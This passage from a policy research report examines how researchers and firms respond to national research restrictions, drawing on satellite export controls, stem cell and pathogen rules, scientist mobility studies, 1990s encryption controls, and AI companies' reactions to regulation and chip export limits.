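The 1.9% represents 19 respondents. (Hoffner's table gives 23, apparently because it includes some that did not use the export control system.) Most of the 19 had set up a separate facility abroad to handle foreign business. One very large company had a full production line in France for all its customers outside the United States. Other locations included Canada, Northern Ireland and East Asia. These facilities are a form of jurisdictional arbitrage, but opening one is a smaller step than leaving the United States.

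The survey probably measured relocation better than lost customers, because a company knows whether it has opened a plant abroad but has to guess why a foreign customer stopped buying. Companies that wanted looser rules also had a reason to blame the rules, and they could choose only from a list of harms. *Tilting at windmills* (Burris 2010), a law thesis on the reform debate, found few if any unequivocal supporters of the system, so most of the people producing evidence about it wanted it changed. On the other hand, the survey would have missed any company that had left the United States entirely. The figures also count organisations without weighting them by size, although one very large company moving a product line could matter more than a dozen small ones doing so.

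Even with these reservations, the gap between 22.5% and 1.9% is wide. Buyers could respond to the controls by switching suppliers, which was much easier than moving a factory. The survey offices attribute the low 1.9% figure to the significant resources that relocation takes. American companies also had little to gain by leaving. In the 2007 study, foreign sales made up only 6% to 10.5% of their space revenue, while the US government accounted for more than half of their domestic revenue.

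In 2007, between a quarter and a third of companies had considered giving up exports and selling only to domestic customers. Small suppliers had the strongest reason to do so, because complying with the controls cost them 6% to 8% of their foreign sales, compared with about 1% for the largest manufacturers. Other companies licensed their technology to foreign firms. One very small company had licensees in Europe and Japan that were using its technology to build their own thrusters. Another said it had to license its designs overseas to survive, even though it knew this would create future competitors.

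There is less evidence about where scientists and engineers went, because neither survey tracked individual careers. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, said in 2010 that European manufacturers were using the ITAR-free label to attract customers and some of the best scientists and engineers. Employment at the companies in the 2007 study grew by 22% between 2003 and 2006, and none reported layoffs because of export controls. But the rules made it harder to hire foreigners, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can require an export licence even inside the United States. One large company said it had stopped hiring foreign nationals. Some of the engineers it would have hired presumably took jobs with its competitors.

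In the 2014 survey, 28% of the universities that used the export control system had changed their research spending because of it, compared with 9% of companies. Some universities had dropped projects because they could not easily include foreign partners or students. One said it could no longer launch educational instruments on foreign rockets because its partners abroad did not want to deal with ITAR. These answers mostly describe research that stopped or changed, and don't show how much of it was done abroad instead.

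No published econometric study seems to compare the satellite industry with a similar industry outside the controls. The closest is a master's thesis, *Exploring the Effects of International Traffic in Arms Regulations Restrictions on Innovation* (Landry 2010), which combined interviews with data from the 2007 survey. It found no significant evidence of a direct effect on innovation in the American space industry, though there may have been indirect effects. Companies' research spending was rising by about 8% a year at the time. Yet American manufacturers had not introduced a new basic satellite design since 1999, while European manufacturers had introduced three in five years. The controls are only one possible cause of the difference, because European governments were investing directly in their commercial manufacturers.

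### The return to Commerce rules, and China

According to Hoffner, some congressional staff said ITAR-free satellites were the most compelling argument for reform. In early 2013 Congress allowed the president to move satellites off the munitions list, and most commercial ones returned to Commerce Department rules in November 2014. Satellites with military functions stayed under ITAR, as did sixteen technologies that the military considered critical. Commerce licences are free to apply for and last four years by default. Companies can sell many products to close allies without a licence.

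The 2014 change removed much of the burden on trade with allied countries, where most of the industry's foreign customers were, but Congress kept the embargo on China, the original target of the 1999 law. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who oversaw the reform, said in 2016 that no American content could go to China, however minor, even inside a foreign-made product. The embargo was still in force when Hoffner wrote in May 2020. A European manufacturer that wants to launch from China therefore still has a reason to avoid American parts.

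If the controls were meant to deny China modern communications satellites, they largely failed, though it is hard to tell whether they slowed China down. They did stop trade, and according to The Space Review, no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American export rules between the change in the law and early 2006. Instead, they placed more than six orders with European and Israeli manufacturers. China also developed its own communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

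The controls may have done more to hold back China's launch business. Seven of the 21 rockets that carried Iridium's satellites into orbit between 1997 and 1999 were Chinese. After 1999, customers who wanted a Chinese launch generally had to find a satellite without American parts. But losing American suppliers also gave China more reason to develop its own, so the controls could have delayed some Chinese capabilities while speeding up others. Hoffner recommended research on this question before any further change to the rules.

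Congress was most worried about missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times, later reports concluded that the information China obtained had not significantly helped its nuclear weapons programme. The leak that prompted the law may therefore have done less harm than Congress feared, but nobody knows what Chinese engineers would have learned by launching American satellites for another decade.

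## How quickly do researchers and firms move, and what decides it?

In the four cases, orders and single laboratory steps crossed borders more readily than scientists or factories did.

| | Stem cells (2001) | Pathogens (2014) | Embryo editing | Satellites (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of restriction | Funding limit | Temporary funding pause | Prohibition on pregnancies; research often legal | Export control |
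| First visible response | American output fell behind the expected level | Projects stopped or sought exemptions | A New York clinic sent an embryo to Mexico for transfer (a related technique) | Foreign customers ordered from European makers |
| Time to that response | Same year, and partly before the rule | At once | About 14 years after the FDA first required permission | One to two years |
| Who moved | One leading scientist, perhaps a few more in 2003 | Nobody on record | The patient travelled; the laboratory stayed | 19 of 995 organisations surveyed, mostly by opening a site abroad |
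| What moved without them | Probably some making of new cell lines | Unknown | The transfer of one embryo | Orders for satellites and parts |
| Strength of evidence | Good on American losses, weak on gains abroad | Weak | One documented case, none for editing itself | Fair on lost orders, better on relocation |

The times in the table cover very different events. A laboratory can stop work, or a customer can switch suppliers, without anyone relocating. There are too few moves of people and facilities to estimate a typical speed, so it helps to look at how scientists respond to other changes in the places where they work.

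### Star scientists and state taxes

American states often change their taxes, which makes them slightly better or worse places to work. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) used these changes to study star scientists, defined as those in the top 5% for patents over the previous ten years. Patent applications list each inventor's home state, so someone who applied from Illinois one year and Texas the next counts as a mover. They counted moves between every pair of states from 1977 to 2009 and related them to changes in the tax gap between the two. They compared each pair with itself over time to remove the effect of fixed attractions such as Silicon Valley, and also adjusted for anything that affected a whole region in a given year.

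When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the net flow of star scientists towards it rose by about 1.8% in the long run. The figure for corporate taxes was similar. These percentages apply only to the small number of scientists who move in any year, so the absolute effects are small. New York had 1,118 star scientists when it cut its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006, and Moretti and Wilson estimate that the cut gained it about three more a year. That estimate may be too high, because New York had 66 arrivals and 66 departures in 2005, and applying the 1.8% figure to those gives a gain of between one and two.

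Scientists did not start moving before the tax changes, which supports the view that the taxes caused the moves. The response was small in the first year and tended to grow afterwards.

University and government scientists showed no detectable response to either tax. Moretti and Wilson suggest that academics care less about pay and more about colleagues and prestige. If so, a tax study may understate how strongly academics would react to a rule against their research, because the rule would stop that work without changing their pay.

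Moving to another country is harder than moving between US states. Moretti and Wilson cite research by Akcigit and colleagues on inventors and national income taxes. It found that a 1% change in the tax variable went with a change of about 1% in the number of foreign inventors in a country, but only about 0.03% in the number of domestic ones. People who have already emigrated seem much more willing to move countries again than others are to leave for the first time.

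### Grants, colleagues and teenage children

In *Why Do Scientists Move (and Why Should We Care)?*, Ganguli (2016) describes a study in which she and two colleagues compiled the career histories of 10,004 elite American life scientists and looked for moves of at least 50 miles. More productive scientists moved more often. Those with strong colleagues nearby moved less, as did those who had recently won an NIH grant, perhaps because federally funded projects are hard to transfer to another institution.

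Scientists were also much less likely to move while their children were aged 14 to 17. Long-distance moves peaked just before the oldest child started high school and again after the youngest finished. A scientist whose only child is 14 when a restriction begins may wait about four years before leaving, and by then the restriction may have ended.

The finding about grants suggests that cancelling all of a scientist's funding is more likely to make them leave than restricting part of it. Under the 2001 stem cell rule, scientists could keep their federal grants for other work, which gave them a reason to stay. A scientist who loses every grant no longer has that reason and has more to gain by moving.

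### Departures from American science since 2025

*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that the US government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in NIH and National Science Foundation grants in the first months of 2025, affecting about 3,800 projects. NIH's total spending had largely caught up by the end of the financial year, but the agency had funded about 3,500 fewer grants than its average over the previous decade. More than 1,400 international students and scholars lost their visas or legal immigration status.

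These measures were broader than a restriction on one line of research, and a scientist who leaves because money is short isn't necessarily seeking looser rules. But in this case we can compare what scientists told pollsters with what they later did.

In March 2025, three quarters of the American researchers who answered a *Nature* poll were thinking of moving abroad, according to Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad*. That was about 1,200 people, in a country with around two million researchers. People who want to leave are probably more likely to answer a poll about leaving.

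Azoulay and colleagues had a better sample, because they had assembled it before the cuts began, for a study of laboratory management. That same month they surveyed 916 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine. According to ITIF, a technology policy think tank, 72% said they were likely to stay in the United States, while 93% recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The response rate was only 8.3%, although those who replied resembled those who didn't on most of the characteristics the researchers could check.

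Researchers who consider moving may also have no position to go to. In a survey of early-career physician-scientists described in CIDRAP's *Survey*, 43.9% had considered moving abroad for better working conditions, but only 10.4% had heard from an institution in another country. The pilot of Choose Europe for Science, the European Union's main recruitment scheme, will fund hundreds of researchers, who can come from any country.

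Nobody has a national count of the scientists who have left the United States, and Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the overall change as impossible to quantify. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities said in the report that almost any university's head of research could name one or two top faculty members who had gone. beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs* quotes a count by the journal *Science* of 10,109 people with doctorates in science and health who left federal jobs in 2025. But that number includes retirements, and many of the others may have found new jobs in the United States.

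The best data on actual departures cover new physics PhDs. The American Institute of Physics asks them each winter where they are living. Mulvey (2026), in *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*, reports that 29% of the non-citizens who graduated in 2024–25 had left the country by the following winter, up from 16% a year earlier, the largest one-year rise in about 30 years of data. Among US citizens the share rose from about 5% to almost 12%, but over two years, so some of the increase may have come before the cuts. The institute did not ask why people left, but Mulvey attributes at least part of the rise among non-citizens to changes in funding and visas.

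This fast response came from people who had to find a new job anyway. It also suggests roughly how much to discount surveys of intentions. In the biomedical survey, the share likely to stay fell by 15.8% among citizens and 30.8% among non-citizens. Actual departures among physicists rose by a little under half as much, about 7 percentage points for citizens and 13 for non-citizens. The two surveys cover different fields, so the similar ratio in both groups may be a coincidence. No such comparison is possible for established scientists, and the gap between their intentions and departures is probably much wider.

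Individual accounts give some idea of how long a move takes. The American physicist Kenneth Long moved to France in February 2026 through a recruitment programme that France's national research centre had opened ten months earlier, in April 2025. That is quick, but Long had already spent much of a previous job at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist who left California for Helsinki, told the Associated Press that school safety and gun violence had worried her before her colleagues' grants began to stall. Her departure, like most, would be hard to attribute to a single policy.

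### Scientists under investigation

Governments can put legal pressure on particular researchers instead of on a field. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. According to Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, typically for failing to disclose Chinese connections on grant applications. By 2022 the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Scientists who feared being next might have reduced their risk by avoiding federal grants, but not by changing research topic. In the paper's survey, 45% of grant holders said they now wanted to avoid federal grants. In the same survey, 61% had thought about leaving the country. Xie and colleagues warn that their method of recruiting respondents probably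 exaggerated the harm.

They also measured actual moves by tracing scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from American institutions and later from foreign ones. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, reports 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% rise after the initiative began. If that rise is from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018. If departures had kept growing at their earlier pace, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than did. Some of those 800 must have left for reasons other than the initiative, since China was also offering more research money, prestige and pay. Xie and colleagues describe the number who have returned to China as very small compared with the total number of Chinese-American scientists and engineers.

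Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used public CVs to compare ethnically Chinese graduate students with other students before and after 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to worsen. By 2019 ethnically Chinese students had become 15% less likely to enter an American PhD programme. Those who entered one had become only 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country.

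The United States therefore lost more people before they arrived to study than after they graduated, and a count of departures would miss those who never came. Some work also seems to have stopped rather than moved abroad. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States published 2% to 6% less than similar colleagues after 2016, and the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7%.

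### When is moving worth it?

Most of these findings fit a simple rule. A researcher or firm moves when:

yearly loss that moving would avoid × expected years of restriction > one-off cost of moving

The yearly loss includes the delays, abandoned projects and compliance costs that remain after the researcher or firm has made the best of its options at home. The cost of moving includes lost colleagues, equipment, funding and customers, plus any legal risk. In Moretti and Wilson's more formal version, each scientist compares every possible destination and has personal reasons for preferring some places. A tax rise in their model drives out only the people who were already close to leaving, while everyone else stays and bears the loss.

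The table applies the rule to three invented cases with made-up numbers. Losses and costs are both in months of normal output so that they can be compared.

| Invented figures | Tenured academic | Start-up | Large manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss that moving would avoid | 2.4 months | 12 months | 0.36 months |
| Expected length of the restriction | 3 years | 3 years | 15 years |
| Total cost of staying | 7.2 months | 36 months | 5.4 months |
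| Cost of moving | 18 months | 9 months | 36 months |
| Restriction must last longer than this to justify moving | 7.5 years | 9 months | 100 years |
| Decision | Stay | Move | Stay |

The restriction blocks 40% of the academic's research, but half of the freed time goes into other useful projects, so the academic loses 20%, or 2.4 months a year. By moving, the academic would lose a year and a half to building a new laboratory, hiring new staff and applying to unfamiliar funders. Tenure matters because the academic can change subject and still have a salary.

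The start-up has only one product, so the restriction stops all its work. Moving is cheap because it has a few employees and rents its laboratory. But if investors won't pay for nine months without progress, or the company can't sell its product from the new location, it is more likely to close than to move.

The manufacturer makes 10% of its sales abroad and loses a fifth of those, or 2% of its output. Compliance costs it another 1%. It would have to lose far more than 3% a year to justify abandoning its factories and government contracts. It might still open a smaller plant abroad for foreign customers. If the plant cost three months of output and recovered two thirds of the 5.4-month loss, the company would gain 0.6 months of output. Most of the 19 organisations in the satellite survey had done something similar.

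The rule overstates how many people will move when they don't know how long a restriction will last. Suppose a scientist loses four months of output for each year under a restriction, and would lose 18 months by moving. The restriction is equally likely to last one year or ten. Its expected length is 5.5 years, so staying until it ends would lose the scientist 22 months on average, and under the rule the scientist should move at once. But a scientist who waits a year, and moves only if the restriction is still in place, loses four months plus a 50% chance of another 18. That averages 13 months, which is less than the loss from either moving at once or staying throughout. A restriction that might soon end can therefore keep people at home even when the expected loss from staying is high.

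### What the rule explains in the four cases

Virologists had little private funding, yet none is known to have emigrated because of the 2014 pause. The pause looked temporary at first, and exemptions and other virus research made it easier to wait. Moving would also have helped little unless a foreign funder was willing to pay, because the pause applied even to Ron Fouchier's American-funded experiments in the Netherlands.

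Replacement funding at home made it easier for stem cell scientists to stay, but the requirement to use separate laboratories made staying more expensive. A scientist who had to buy a second set of equipment to continue in Boston was already spending part of what it would have cost to start again in Britain. Colleagues probably gave these scientists less reason to stay than they do in older fields, because few laboratories anywhere had experience with the cells. A good offer from one of those laboratories could be enough to persuade a scientist to move, as it may have been for Roger Pedersen.

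Moving abroad would have cost satellite makers far more than the foreign sales they might have recovered, while their customers could buy elsewhere. The manufacturers also knew that leaving the United States would not free them from controls on technology they had developed there.

The embryo-editing companies most resemble the start-up in the table, yet none is known to have moved its laboratory, probably because the ban on pregnancies costs them little until they have a safe technique to sell. Once they have one, the ban will cost them much more each year, and the rule will predict that they leave. John Zhang had already reached that point with mitochondrial replacement, and because he had a clinic in Mexico, he could move one step of the procedure there cheaply.

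These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured the costs involved, so the rule can be made to fit almost any outcome. The 2026 American policy on pathogen research, which has no end date, is a better test. If the rule is right, the policy should lead more researchers to leave than the 2014 pause did, provided someone abroad will pay for the work.

### Why partners and rivals usually come first

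A researcher loses much less time by working with a foreign partner than by moving. The partner already has a laboratory, staff and permission to do the work, and only the restricted step has to be done abroad. If the academic in the table could hand that step to a partner and lost one month a year to travel and coordination, the total over three years would be three months, compared with 7.2 for staying without a partner and 18 for moving. The arrangement is also easy to end if the restriction is lifted. These advantages probably explain why American stem cell papers with foreign co-authors held up better after 2001 than papers with only American authors.

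Where governments restrict this route, as export controls and the 2026 pathogen policy do, some researchers will give up the work and others will have a stronger reason to emigrate.

Work can shift abroad without anyone moving when foreign rivals can already do it. A European satellite maker with a working factory could take an order as soon as an American bid ran into delays. Foreign work grows more slowly where few people know how to do it, as with embryonic stem cells in 2001.

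Newcomers are the next most likely to go elsewhere. A student choosing a PhD programme has no laboratory to give up, and a new graduate has to look for a job anyway. Newcomers showed the largest measured responses in both the physics data and the research by Flynn and colleagues. Established scientists usually leave later, if at all.

Firms with sites in several places can respond without asking anyone to emigrate. Moretti and Wilson found that when companies kept 10% more of their income after a state's corporate tax, the average multi-state firm's share of star scientists in that state rose by 0.7 percentage points. Some of that increase could come from new hiring, which a count of people who moved would not include.

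## How easily could AI research move?

An AI model is a computer file, and researchers can train one on rented chips in another country without moving there. That should make AI research easier to move than work on stem cells, viruses or satellites. But the leading AI companies need far more expensive equipment than any biology laboratory, and most of it is in the United States.

### What ties AI research to a place

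Access to chips does the most to keep AI research where it is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A company that left the United States would therefore still be competing for the same chips.

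The chips also need buildings and electricity. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A company could fly its chips abroad, but it would have to find somewhere with enough power to run them.

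A data centre can be used from another country, since many owners rent out capacity over the internet. Most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the leading labs, according to Epoch AI. A lab that moved could therefore in principle rent what it needed, though often from the same five American companies.

Skilled people are spread more widely than chips. Stanford HAI counted 220,520 top AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain. The data exclude China, so they can't be used to calculate each country's share of the world total. The United States still gains more of these people than it loses, but its net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025 (both 12-month rolling averages). The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and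 80% in the last year. Fewer people are arriving, but these figures don't show that established researchers are leaving.

It also matters how close together these people work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so an engineer who is unhappy at one can join the other without moving house. A lab that moved to a city with no rivals might find it easier to keep staff but harder to recruit them.

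Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. That was 23 times the Chinese figure, though the comparison leaves out money the Chinese government channels through its own funds (The Next Web, 2026). China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But investors can fund companies abroad and customers can buy from them, so access to money and customers does less to keep a company in a country than access to chips does.

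Government contracts matter less to AI companies than they did to satellite makers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is little compared with what Google or OpenAI earns from other customers.

The United States has a larger lead in chips and money than in results. Of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, 50 came from the United States and 30 from China. In March 2026, the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in the comparison Stanford HAI uses. If the United States restricted AI research, strong competitors would already be at work elsewhere.

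### What AI companies did when rules tightened

A company can move its headquarters, staff, training runs or product launches. In the best-known episodes, companies moved only some of these.

| Episode | Headquarters | Staff | Training runs | Product launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) and SB 53 (in force) | No leading lab appears to have left | No reported exodus | No reported change | No reported withdrawal |
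| European Union rules on data and competition | Stayed | Research offices stayed | No reported change | Delayed by up to ten months |
| Manus | Moved from Beijing to Singapore | Key staff moved | Used other companies' models | No delay reported |
| Chinese firms short of American chips | Stayed in China | Mostly stayed | Some moved to South-East Asia | No delay reported |

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI claimed that companies would leave the state if the bill passed. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a risk that companies would incorporate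 in other jurisdictions or not release their models in California. Companies could do either without moving any researchers.

Wiener replied that leaving would make no sense because the bill would still apply to companies that left, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. To escape the bill, a company would have had to stop doing business in California, a much bigger sacrifice than relocating.

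Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the warnings were never tested. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that Wiener also sponsored. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. No leading lab appears to have left California because of it. But publishing a plan requires little of companies this large, so the fact that they stayed is weak evidence about how they would respond to a stricter law.

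In the European Union, companies have delayed products and kept their researchers in place. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on European users' posts. The assistant launched there in March 2025. Apple also announced in June 2024 that it would hold back AI features in Europe, citing EU competition law, and released the main ones the following spring. Meta kept its AI research laboratory in Paris throughout. The rules concerned Europeans' data and products sold to Europeans, so moving the researchers would not have helped.

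Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks for users, began in Beijing in 2022. According to Caixin Global (2026), the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company in April 2025, and Manus moved to Singapore that July amid pressure from the United States. Fintech News Singapore reports that it took its headquarters and key staff. Manus could leave within months partly because it had built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and had no large training cluster to leave behind.

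Many Chinese start-ups have incorporated in Singapore or elsewhere to sidestep the US-China rivalry, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. DIGITIMES Asia calls this "Singapore washing". It seemed to have worked for Manus. Meta agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion, and by March 2026 around 100 employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices.

On 27 April 2026, China's main planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in a one-line statement (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). It ordered the companies to undo the deal. During the review, Beijing had reportedly stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China (NTU, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026). A lawyer told Caixin Global that some of Manus's technology fell under Chinese export restrictions, and that the company's move to Singapore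 had helped draw the regulators' attention. It was unclear how Meta could separate from a company it had already absorbed (Gordon, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, 2026), but within two days it was reportedly preparing to do so.

Manus moved in response to American pressure on Chinese companies, and China had not banned its research. Its move is therefore good evidence of how fast a small AI company can relocate, but weaker evidence that a research restriction would make one leave. The founders' experience is also likely to discourage others, because it suggests that entrepreneurs who move a company abroad may still get into trouble when they visit home.

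Larger Chinese companies have stayed in China but looked for chips abroad, because American export controls limit which ones they can buy. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. A training run seems to be the easiest part of an AI company to move, because the engineers can go home afterwards with the finished model or run the training remotely.

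Others have smuggled the chips into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one of Nvidia's main AI chips) by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Trade records are consistent with smuggling. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

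### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States has restricted the spread of software before. For most of the 1990s, companies needed a government licence to export strong encryption software. Diffie and Landau (2000) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government turned to export controls after trying and failing to control cryptographic research and publication. American scientists could study and publish what they liked, but companies could not freely sell the results abroad.

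The rules depended on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer of the time could crack in about a month. A 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to crack, and customers came to expect 128 bits. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product, so the controls weakened security at home too.

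Later in the decade the government let companies export stronger encryption if they promised "key recovery". Under this system an agent would hold a spare key that the authorities could obtain, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains. Many foreign customers concluded that all American encryption had a back door.

Companies that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad couldn't just send their programmers overseas, because the rules also covered technical help from Americans, so they looked for foreign programmers. RSA Data Security, the best-known American encryption company, opened a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999 after months of talks with the Commerce Department. American Banker reported that RSA hired two cryptographers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, and based its first product there on a program they had already written. As long as the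 products contained no American technology and no American employees worked on them, RSA could sell them with keys of any length without a special American licence.

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), advised taking the announcement "with a grain of salt", according to Vin, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list. Baker conceded only that Australia might be somewhat more lenient than the United States.

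Sun Microsystems had tried something similar in 1997. A Moscow company, Elvis+, wrote encryption software using a protocol that Sun had published two years earlier, and Sun planned to sell the software through distributors in third countries. The NSA asked to see the source code, and the product missed its shipping date, according to *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, an account by the law firm Steptoe. Elvis+ later became part of an American company. Schneier's *International Cryptography* lists other American firms that bought foreign encryption companies, including one in Sweden.

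RSA and Sun paid foreigners to do encryption work but kept their American teams where they were, and many of the other companies doing this work abroad had always been foreign. So "left" may be the wrong word in a claim carried by Computerwoche, a German trade publication, that a significant part of leading encryption research "left the United States" for countries such as Finland, Russia and India.

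The foreign supply of encryption products did grow. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries about 17 months earlier. A group campaigning for looser rules helped to pay for the study. The internet was also raising demand for encryption everywhere, so the rules may not have caused the growth. The researchers didn't systematically update their earlier count of 963 American products, so the study doesn't show whether the American share fell.

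The growth of Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, is easier to connect to the controls. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a presidential advisory committee whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but it had made the other sales possible. Jim Bidzos, who had run RSA for 13 years, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 1999 that American companies were losing sales of entire systems because they lacked one security feature. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Brokat's case supports him. An AI restriction might have the same effect if it kept American companies from offering one capability that customers insisted on.

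The US government lifted most of its controls on encryption on 14 January 2000. Diffie and Landau attribute this mainly to the internet, which made businesses need encryption and made software hard to contain. Volunteers around the world were also writing open-source programs, so there was often no single manufacturer to regulate. A bill to loosen the rules had passed five committees in the House of Representatives, and a federal appeals court had ruled that publishing encryption code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion. The government also wanted to buy commercial software with good security. Competition from abroad added to the pressure, and when European countries lifted their own controls in June 2000, the United States relaxed its rules again within weeks.

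According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit products for review, and the government could still examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau opposed the export policy but judged that it had held back the spread of cryptography for forty of its fifty years.

A finished AI model, like an encryption program, is easy to copy. But a few programmers with ordinary computers could write good encryption software, and nobody can yet build a leading AI model that way. The encryption case will become a better guide to AI if building a leading model comes to require less computing power.

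### What changes if capable AI needs fewer chips

Modest-compute AI is capable AI that could be trained without a large, easily noticed cluster of specialised chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of ability had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement halves every eight months, the same model will take about 4,400 chips in three years. At the slow end of the range it will take about 17,000, and at the fast end about 700. These estimates hold only if the trend continues and chips don't improve, though chips will improve.

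More recent examples support this. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The saving in computing power could be more or less than 90-fold, because it also depends on how much data each model was trained on, and the benchmarks test only some of the models' abilities. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said the main training run for its V3 model in 2024 cost about $5.6 million and used 2,048 chips. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, which a group starting from nothing would also have to pay for.

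The leading companies use the same savings to build more capable models. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. A small group may therefore be able to match a model from a few years ago but still be far behind the newest ones.

If a dangerous capability did come within reach of a few thousand chips, the ties to a place would weaken unevenly.

A group could buy or rent 4,400 chips in many countries. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 150 times as many have already been smuggled into China.

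Running 100,000 chips takes about 140 megawatts of power, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Few sites can supply that much at short notice. Running 4,400 chips takes about 6 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre can supply.

**Visibility.** A 140-megawatt site shows up in satellite pictures and the electricity company's records, but a 6-megawatt training run could share a building with a bank's computers. The smaller run is easier to move abroad unnoticed. It is also easier to carry out at home in breach of the rule, so some people who would have emigrated might stay.

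**People.** AI research still needs people who know how to train models, and cheaper methods may take more skill. Embryonic stem cell research needed little equipment compared with AI, yet in 2001 only a handful of laboratories could do it. Knowledge of AI should spread faster, because researchers publish many of their methods and anyone can download some models and build on them. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people would have to move.

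One rich backer could pay for a small training run, though good researchers would still be expensive. A company that wanted to sell its model would still need access to large markets, and their governments could refuse it. A group that planned to give the model away or use it in secret would not need that access.

**Legal risk.** A researcher with access to cheap computing could still be prosecuted. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a maximum prison term of 20 years. Most people with families and careers in the United States would hesitate to risk that, though the risk matters less to someone who never plans to return.

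Lower computing needs would probably help research groups already abroad more than researchers who emigrate. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and universities produced one, largely because universities can't afford the chips. If the cost of the necessary computing fell far enough, laboratories in Germany, India or Britain could take up work that an American rule had stopped, without anyone having to move.

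### Too mobile to restrict, or too concentrated to leave?

A good deal of this evidence supports the view that national restrictions are futile. Manus changed countries in a few months. Chinese companies have trained models in Malaysia, and smugglers have evaded the export controls on a large scale. The encryption controls collapsed even though the United States dominated the software industry.

The opposing argument is that leading AI work is more concentrated than biology has been, so a restriction in one country would reach most of it. Five companies own most of the chips, and a lab that wanted to leave would have to find another country with enough chips. None of the four relocation episodes above involved a company moving its own large training cluster and staff abroad.

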